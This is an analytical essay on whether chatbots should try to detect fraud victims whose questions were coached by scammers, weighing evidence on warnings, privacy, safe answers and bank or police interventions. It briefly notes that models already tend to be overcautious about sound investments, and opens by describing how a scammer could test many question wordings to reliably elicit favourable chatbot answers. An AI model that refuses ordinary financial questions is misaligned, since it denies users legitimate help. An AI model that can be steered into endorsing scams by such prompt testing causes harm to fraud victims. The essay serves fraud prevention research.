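A fraudster can use the same public chatbots as his victims. He could write 30 versions of a question, ask each one ten times, and keep the version that most reliably drew a favourable answer. Software could run these 300 short conversations for him. He needs a reliable question because the answer has to be favourable when the victim asks, whereas one lucky reply is enough for a screenshot.

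No scammers are known to have tested victims' questions in this way, but some have done similar things. OpenAI describes an investment scam, probably run from Nigeria, whose operators asked ChatGPT to check their advertisements against a social media platform's rules. Scammers in Cambodia had the model remove em dashes from its writing, apparently because people had come to see them as a sign of AI. If scammers learned that chatbots treated pasted text as suspicious, they could just as easily tell victims to use their own words.

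Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds train new operators with standard playbooks and scripts, which include ways to manage objections. A coached question that worked could be added to these scripts and spread quickly. An AI company might then notice the same unusual question arriving from many unconnected accounts. Scammers could avoid this by having a model reword the question for each victim, but they would then be less sure of the answer.

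Publishing a list of warning signs can therefore help scammers avoid them. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* reviews experiments on a similar problem, in which healthy volunteers pretended to have a brain injury. Those who had learned only about the symptoms were fairly easy to detect, but those who also knew that some tests were designed to catch fakers, and had hints on avoiding detection, often passed. Researchers could limit this problem in the matched-account test by publishing the method and keeping some of the accounts private.

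Signs in the wording are the easiest for a scammer to change. The structure of the fraud is harder to change, because the money has to reach an account he controls and large withdrawals have to fail. Questions about these facts should stay useful for longer, particularly if he hasn't prepared the victim for them. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* reports an experiment in which people read interview transcripts and judged who was lying. They did no better than chance overall when the interviewees had expected the questions, but beat chance on unexpected questions about places and times. The result may not fully apply to deceived investors, because the interviewees knew whether they were lying and a deceived investor may not. But a chatbot would ask such questions to bring out missing facts, and a victim who has rehearsed an answer about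 fees may not have one ready about how she first heard of the platform.

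## Whether chatbots should look for coaching

Even if a model could sometimes recognise a coached question, its developer would still have to decide whether it should try. The case for trying rests on five premises:

1. Scammers coach victims' questions often enough for it to matter.
2. Coaching changes the answers that chatbots give.
3. Models can recognise coached questions with a tolerable number of errors.
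4. Victims are better off when a model acts on what it has recognised.
5. No less intrusive measure would protect victims as well.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent (0.8 to the power of 5). There is no direct evidence on how common coaching is, and the last premise is probably false for most victims, because a chatbot can give an answer that is safe no matter who worded the question. The other three premises have partial support.

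### How common coaching is, and what it changes

A developer that screened for coaching today would be looking for a tactic that nobody has confirmed, and the screening would affect every honest investor who asked a question. But victims who do not know they are being defrauded have no reason to tell the police that their adviser suggested a question for ChatGPT. Operation Level Up, an FBI programme, contacts people while a cryptocurrency fraud is still under way. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), it notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being defrauded.

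Investigators could fill this gap with little extra work. Agents and bank staff who already interview victims could ask whether anyone had suggested consulting a chatbot and, if so, what to type. Until they do, any estimate of how often scammers coach victims this way is a guess, which can justify only measures that burden honest users very little.

The claim that coaching changes answers has better support, although that support is indirect. Powdthavee's results suggest that a scammer would gain little by merely teaching victims to sound keen. Leaving out decisive facts should work better, but how much better is still unknown.

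A chatbot that asks for a missing fact helps the victim whether or not a scammer told her to leave it out, so even this support for detecting coaching is weaker than it looks.

### Suspicion of honest people, and their privacy

If coached questions are rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false. A false alarm about coaching also casts suspicion on someone other than the user. Suppose a man's sister, an accountant, suggests that he ask a chatbot about bond funds and drafts the question for him. If the chatbot replied that someone may be manipulating him, it would insult his sister, who had given good advice, and he might take its next warning less seriously.

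Such replies would probably go most often to people who need help with writing, such as a recent immigrant whose daughter types for her or a disabled man who dictates to a carer, because their questions are partly in someone else's words. A detector that looked for borrowed wording would be least reliable for people who depend on others, and some of these people are also at greater risk of fraud.

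Past conversations would make coaching easier to recognise. They might show that a user's style had suddenly changed, or that she had earlier mentioned a man who wanted their relationship kept secret. They also contain her other questions, perhaps about her health or marriage, and details about people who never agreed to let a company examine them. If a controlling partner reads her account, a note about possible manipulation could put her in danger.

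In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 58 percent of UK adults agreed that banks should share transaction or account data with other banks involved in a payment to help prevent fraud. Only 34 percent said they understood how banks already share it. Private conversations with chatbots reveal much more than payment records do, so support for scanning them could well be lower.

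One reasonable limit would let the assistant use only what the user has said in the current conversation or knowingly allowed it to remember. If she has mentioned the boyfriend before, the assistant can bring him up openly and explain why he might matter. Searching her whole history for signs of manipulation, and keeping a score she can't see, would be much harder to defend.

### Whether warnings change what people do

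The most informative experiment on this question used a mock banking app. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, analysed the choices of 8,958 British adults, who each received one fraudulent and two genuine payment requests. The requests concerned a kitchen renovation, a laptop and overdue tax. Participants earned more if they paid the genuine requests and avoided the fraud.

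When the app showed warnings like those banks already used, 22 percent of people paid the fraudster. Adding messages about the money they could lose and about what other people do lowered this to about 18 percent. The messages had no significant effect on people who encountered the fraud in their third task, which suggests that these people had stopped paying attention.

Prominent buttons to cancel a payment or save it for later worked much better. When the researchers combined these buttons with warnings that appeared only on risky payments, 4 percent of people paid the fraudster, while the share of genuine requests paid fell from 57 to 50 percent. Restricting the warnings to risky payments without the buttons did not significantly reduce fraud, but it raised genuine payments by 8 percentage points, probably because people saw fewer needless warnings.

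For some participants, the app also treated genuine requests as risky. This made no significant difference to fraud and reduced genuine payments by about 3 points. False alarms therefore did limited harm when they led only to a warning and an easy way out. This gives some support for tolerating false alarms from a model if its response is equally mild.

A chatbot could apply the finding about buttons by suggesting a specific next step, such as holding the payment until the user has called the company on a number from an official register. It is uncertain how well this would work on a real victim, because Akesson and colleagues told participants at the start that some requests might be fraudulent, and no scammer was there to explain the warnings away. They considered including an investment scam but left it out of the final experiment.

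The UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned a wider review of behavioural research, Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025). Authorised push payment fraud means tricking people into sending the money themselves. The review favours fewer warnings, aimed at risky payments, because people who constantly see warnings may click through them out of habit. It also suggests that warnings at the payment stage may come too late, when some people have already mentally committed and want to finish. People can consult a chatbot well before that point, which may be its main advantage over a bank's warning.

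Axiom Economics also notes that most studies are done in experimental settings, with less research on whether the same measures work in real life. The main evidence from real victims comes from programmes that contact them directly. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up saved the people it notified in 2025 almost $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The operation stopped one victim from selling her house to invest $500,000. In a 2014 Australian project, about 60 percent of people who received a letter warning of a possible scam stopped sending money overseas for at least six weeks, according to Computerworld's *ACCC intervenes to stop scam victims sending money overseas*.

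Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so some of these people might have stopped anyway. The FBI also has evidence that a chatbot lacks. It traces fraud proceeds through public records of cryptocurrency transactions and works backwards to the victims, so its warning does not depend on what they choose to reveal. Its agents can then keep calling. WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling* reports that one Baltimore agent even phoned victims at work.

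### When a challenge backfires

Even the FBI's warnings sometimes fail. The bureau emailed a woman called Karen to say that she was probably being scammed, but she thought the email was a scam. She told WMAR-2 News that she had invested perhaps more than $3 million in all, some of it after the warning.

A warning can strengthen a victim's trust in a scammer who has told her to expect it, as Aliyah's caller did. Any warning could have this effect, but telling her that someone has coached her adds another risk. She knows how she came to ask the question, so if the claim is wrong, she has a good reason to ignore the rest of the answer. Stating that honest exchanges don't demand tax before releasing a withdrawal is safer because it doesn't depend on a guess about her.

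Two consultants at PA Consulting argue on the website of UK Finance, the banking trade body, that standard warnings no longer work because fraudsters coach their victims in advance. They advise banks on this problem, so they have an interest in calling for more elaborate measures. But banks have also started to rely more on people. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes specialist bank teams that talk to customers about a suspicious payment in real time, in the hope of "breaking the spell". Some customers who had complained about the delay were later grateful. The banks provided no comparable data on how many genuine payments they had held up, so it is hard to tell how much this inconveniences customers who aren't being scammed.

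A warning may also protect the company that gives it instead of the customer. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* describes how some British banks following a voluntary refund code refused refunds to customers who had ignored warnings. A bank could likewise use a chatbot's message about possible coaching to blame the customer, and the AI company could use it to defend itself if she sued. Developers should therefore judge a warning by whether people act on it, not by whether it appears in the record.

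Respect for adults' choices limits what a model may do even when its suspicion is correct. People are free to take their brother's advice, buy a volatile asset and ask a narrow question about it. Giving them a relevant fact doesn't reduce that freedom and may strengthen it, since a fraud victim hasn't chosen the investment she is really making. But if the model refused to discuss crypto until users explained who was advising them, honest investors would have to satisfy it to get ordinary information, and victims could go back to the scammer for an answer.

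### An answer that is safe whoever worded the question

The main alternative to detecting coaching is to make the chatbot's answers safer. To answer safely, the chatbot tells the user what it has and hasn't assessed, asks for missing facts that could change its advice, and points to an official register where one exists. It may confirm a particular fact, but it does not approve an investment when essential details are unknown.

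If someone asks whether a well-known cryptocurrency exchange is legitimate, a correct "yes" could still badly mislead a victim, because many of these frauds involve a genuine exchange. *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025) reports an FBI official's account of how the money moves. The scammer has the victim open an account with a company that handles cryptocurrency, or use a cryptocurrency kiosk, then gives her a wallet address that he controls. She buys real cryptocurrency and loses it when she sends it to that address. Other victims never reach the real exchange, because the scammer's link takes them to a copy.

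A better answer could be:

> The exchange is a real company, but I can't tell whether the site you're using belongs to it or whether the person you're dealing with is honest. I suggest looking the company up in your financial regulator's register and using the contact details there, not a link someone sent you. If anyone has asked you to move crypto from the exchange to another platform or wallet, I recommend not sending it yet. Using a real exchange doesn't make that transfer safe, and you may not be able to reverse it. How did you find this investment, and where would the money go after it leaves the exchange?

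The first sentence keeps the approval and its limit together, which makes it harder for a promoter to crop the limit out of a screenshot. The advice about links helps someone on a copied site, and the advice about transfers helps someone about to send the contents of a genuine account to a scammer. An honest investor loses perhaps half a minute. The answer doesn't depend on who thought of the question, so it would be the same if a scammer had supplied the question word for word.

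If every answer about money were this long, though, people would soon stop reading them. One participant in the Frontier Economics evaluation described online payments that took customers through six to 16 screens, some of them warnings, and complained that the messages could scare people who were paying honest merchants. Models already tend to be too cautious about sound funds. The full answer makes sense when someone seems close to opening an account or sending money, but not when a student asks how exchanges make a profit. For a user who insists on a short answer, one sentence will do: "The exchange is real, but the site or person you're dealing with might not be."

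Some victims would still be deceived, as people in the Which? research were despite making their own checks. A victim could find the exchange in the register and sincerely tell the chatbot that her money will stay there, because the scammer has told her that the second platform is part of the same company. A detector based on her wording would probably miss this too.

Looking for coaching may still help when the evidence comes from outside the user's own words, such as a prompt that arrived through a link or an unusual question repeated across many accounts. If the prompts concerned a new platform, the chatbot company could investigate the platform and warn all users about it, without deciding that any particular user was under someone's influence. This is the best remaining case for looking for coaching, but it is much narrower than a rule that models should screen each question.

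Nobody appears to have compared a safe answer with a coaching detector on fraud victims' questions. The case for the safe answer therefore rests on reasoning about who would benefit, supported by the experiment with banking apps. Researchers could compare the two approaches using the matched accounts described earlier.

### Asking whether someone suggested it

As a middle course, the model can ask a neutral question, such as "Did someone suggest this investment to you, or suggest that you ask me about it?" This doesn't accuse anyone, and the user can decline to answer. Users also know whether someone they met online told them what to type, whereas a detector has to infer it from weak evidence such as punctuation.

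Asking a user who suggested the investment mainly helps the model judge whether it is a fraud. This is worth asking whenever she is about to pay and hasn't explained how she found the offer. Asking who gave her the idea for her question reveals coaching more directly, but it would sound odd in an ordinary conversation. A model could save it for cases with a specific reason to ask, such as when she wants a statement to show her bank.

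An honest reply could greatly change the advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of fraud victims would say that someone they met online had suggested the investment, compared with 5 percent of people with genuine investments, making that reply 12 times as likely from a victim. If the chance of fraud was 5 percent beforehand, that reply raises it to about 39 percent. Any other reply lowers it only to about 2 percent, partly because some victims will hide the truth, so "no, it was my own idea" should not lead the model to drop its other advice.

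Scammers would learn about the question and prepare victims for it. The model could then add, as banks do, "If anyone has told you how to answer, treat that as a warning sign." The warning could help a victim even if she said nothing to the chatbot.

The question is also worth asking even if fraud is rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who see it is about to lose $118,500, the average loss in the FBI's investment fraud complaints, and that the question stops one in ten of them from losing the money. It then saves an average of about $1.19 each time a model asks. If an honest user takes ten seconds to reply and values her time at $36 an hour, the reply costs her 10 cents. This leaves out annoyance, which would grow if the model asked in every conversation, so asking once per planned investment is probably enough.

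If the user does mention an online boyfriend, the model should not claim to know that he is a criminal. It could explain that the arrangement resembles a common fraud and suggest that she send nothing more until someone he didn't introduce has checked where the money goes. According to Ward, FBI supervisor Julia MacBeth told reporters that agents who call victims are "trying to disrupt everything that they believe is true". This may be even harder for a chatbot, and a blunt verdict on the relationship could lead the victim to end the conversation before she has heard the practical advice.

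### Who should do more than warn

Some victims will keep paying no matter what anyone tells them. Mothership (2026) reported that a 75-year-old woman in Singapore lost about S$600,000 over three to four years to a man who claimed to be Elon Musk and said he needed help saving his business. The payments ended only when the police had her banking restricted.

The police used the Protection from Scams Act 2025, which lets them order banks to block the transactions of anyone they suspect is being scammed. MyJoyOnline reported that some members of parliament called the measure intrusive. The police may use an order only as a last resort. It lasts 30 days, and they can renew it up to five times, for about six months in all. The person can still withdraw money for living expenses, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. By 15 February 2026, the police had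 issued only 12 orders and lifted one of them, the minister told parliament (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026).

Overriding an adult's decision about her own money is easiest to justify when there is strong evidence of fraud beyond what she has said, she is about to lose a large sum that would be hard to recover, and milder steps have failed. Whoever overrides her decision should also be answerable for mistakes and offer a way to appeal. A chatbot company rarely meets these conditions. It may have only one side of a conversation, and it usually can't see where the money is going.

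Banks are in a better position, since they can see the payee and hold the payment. Since October 2024, British law has let them hold payments for longer when they suspect fraud. In the same month, British payment firms became responsible for reimbursing most victims of this kind of fraud. Losses sent over Faster Payments, the country's main instant payment system, then fell by around 21 percent, or £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*. Scams involving international payments increased, so some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Still, the reimbursement requirement gave firms a reason to stop fraudulent payments without anyone having to read a victim's conversations with a chatbot.

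Victims also need help from people because they may become suicidal when they accept that they have been defrauded. A chatbot can offer a crisis line, but it can't send someone to their home. In 2025 the FBI referred 38 of the people it had notified to specialists for suicide intervention, and agents stayed in contact with victims at risk until local police arrived.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) would extend the orders beyond banks to "other service providers", which might have to limit services, disable accounts or disclose information. Applying such an order to a scammer's account would be fairly easy to defend, but cutting off a victim's access to a chatbot would probably do harm, because it could remove one of the few sources of advice the scammer doesn't control.

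An AI assistant that can make payments for its user has a role closer to a bank's. If the user tells it to send her savings to a new wallet, it can see the recipient and the amount, and it would carry out the transfer itself. It could reasonably pause, ask who gave her the address, and decline to send the money if her answers pointed clearly to fraud. She could still make the payment through her bank, which could also try to stop it.
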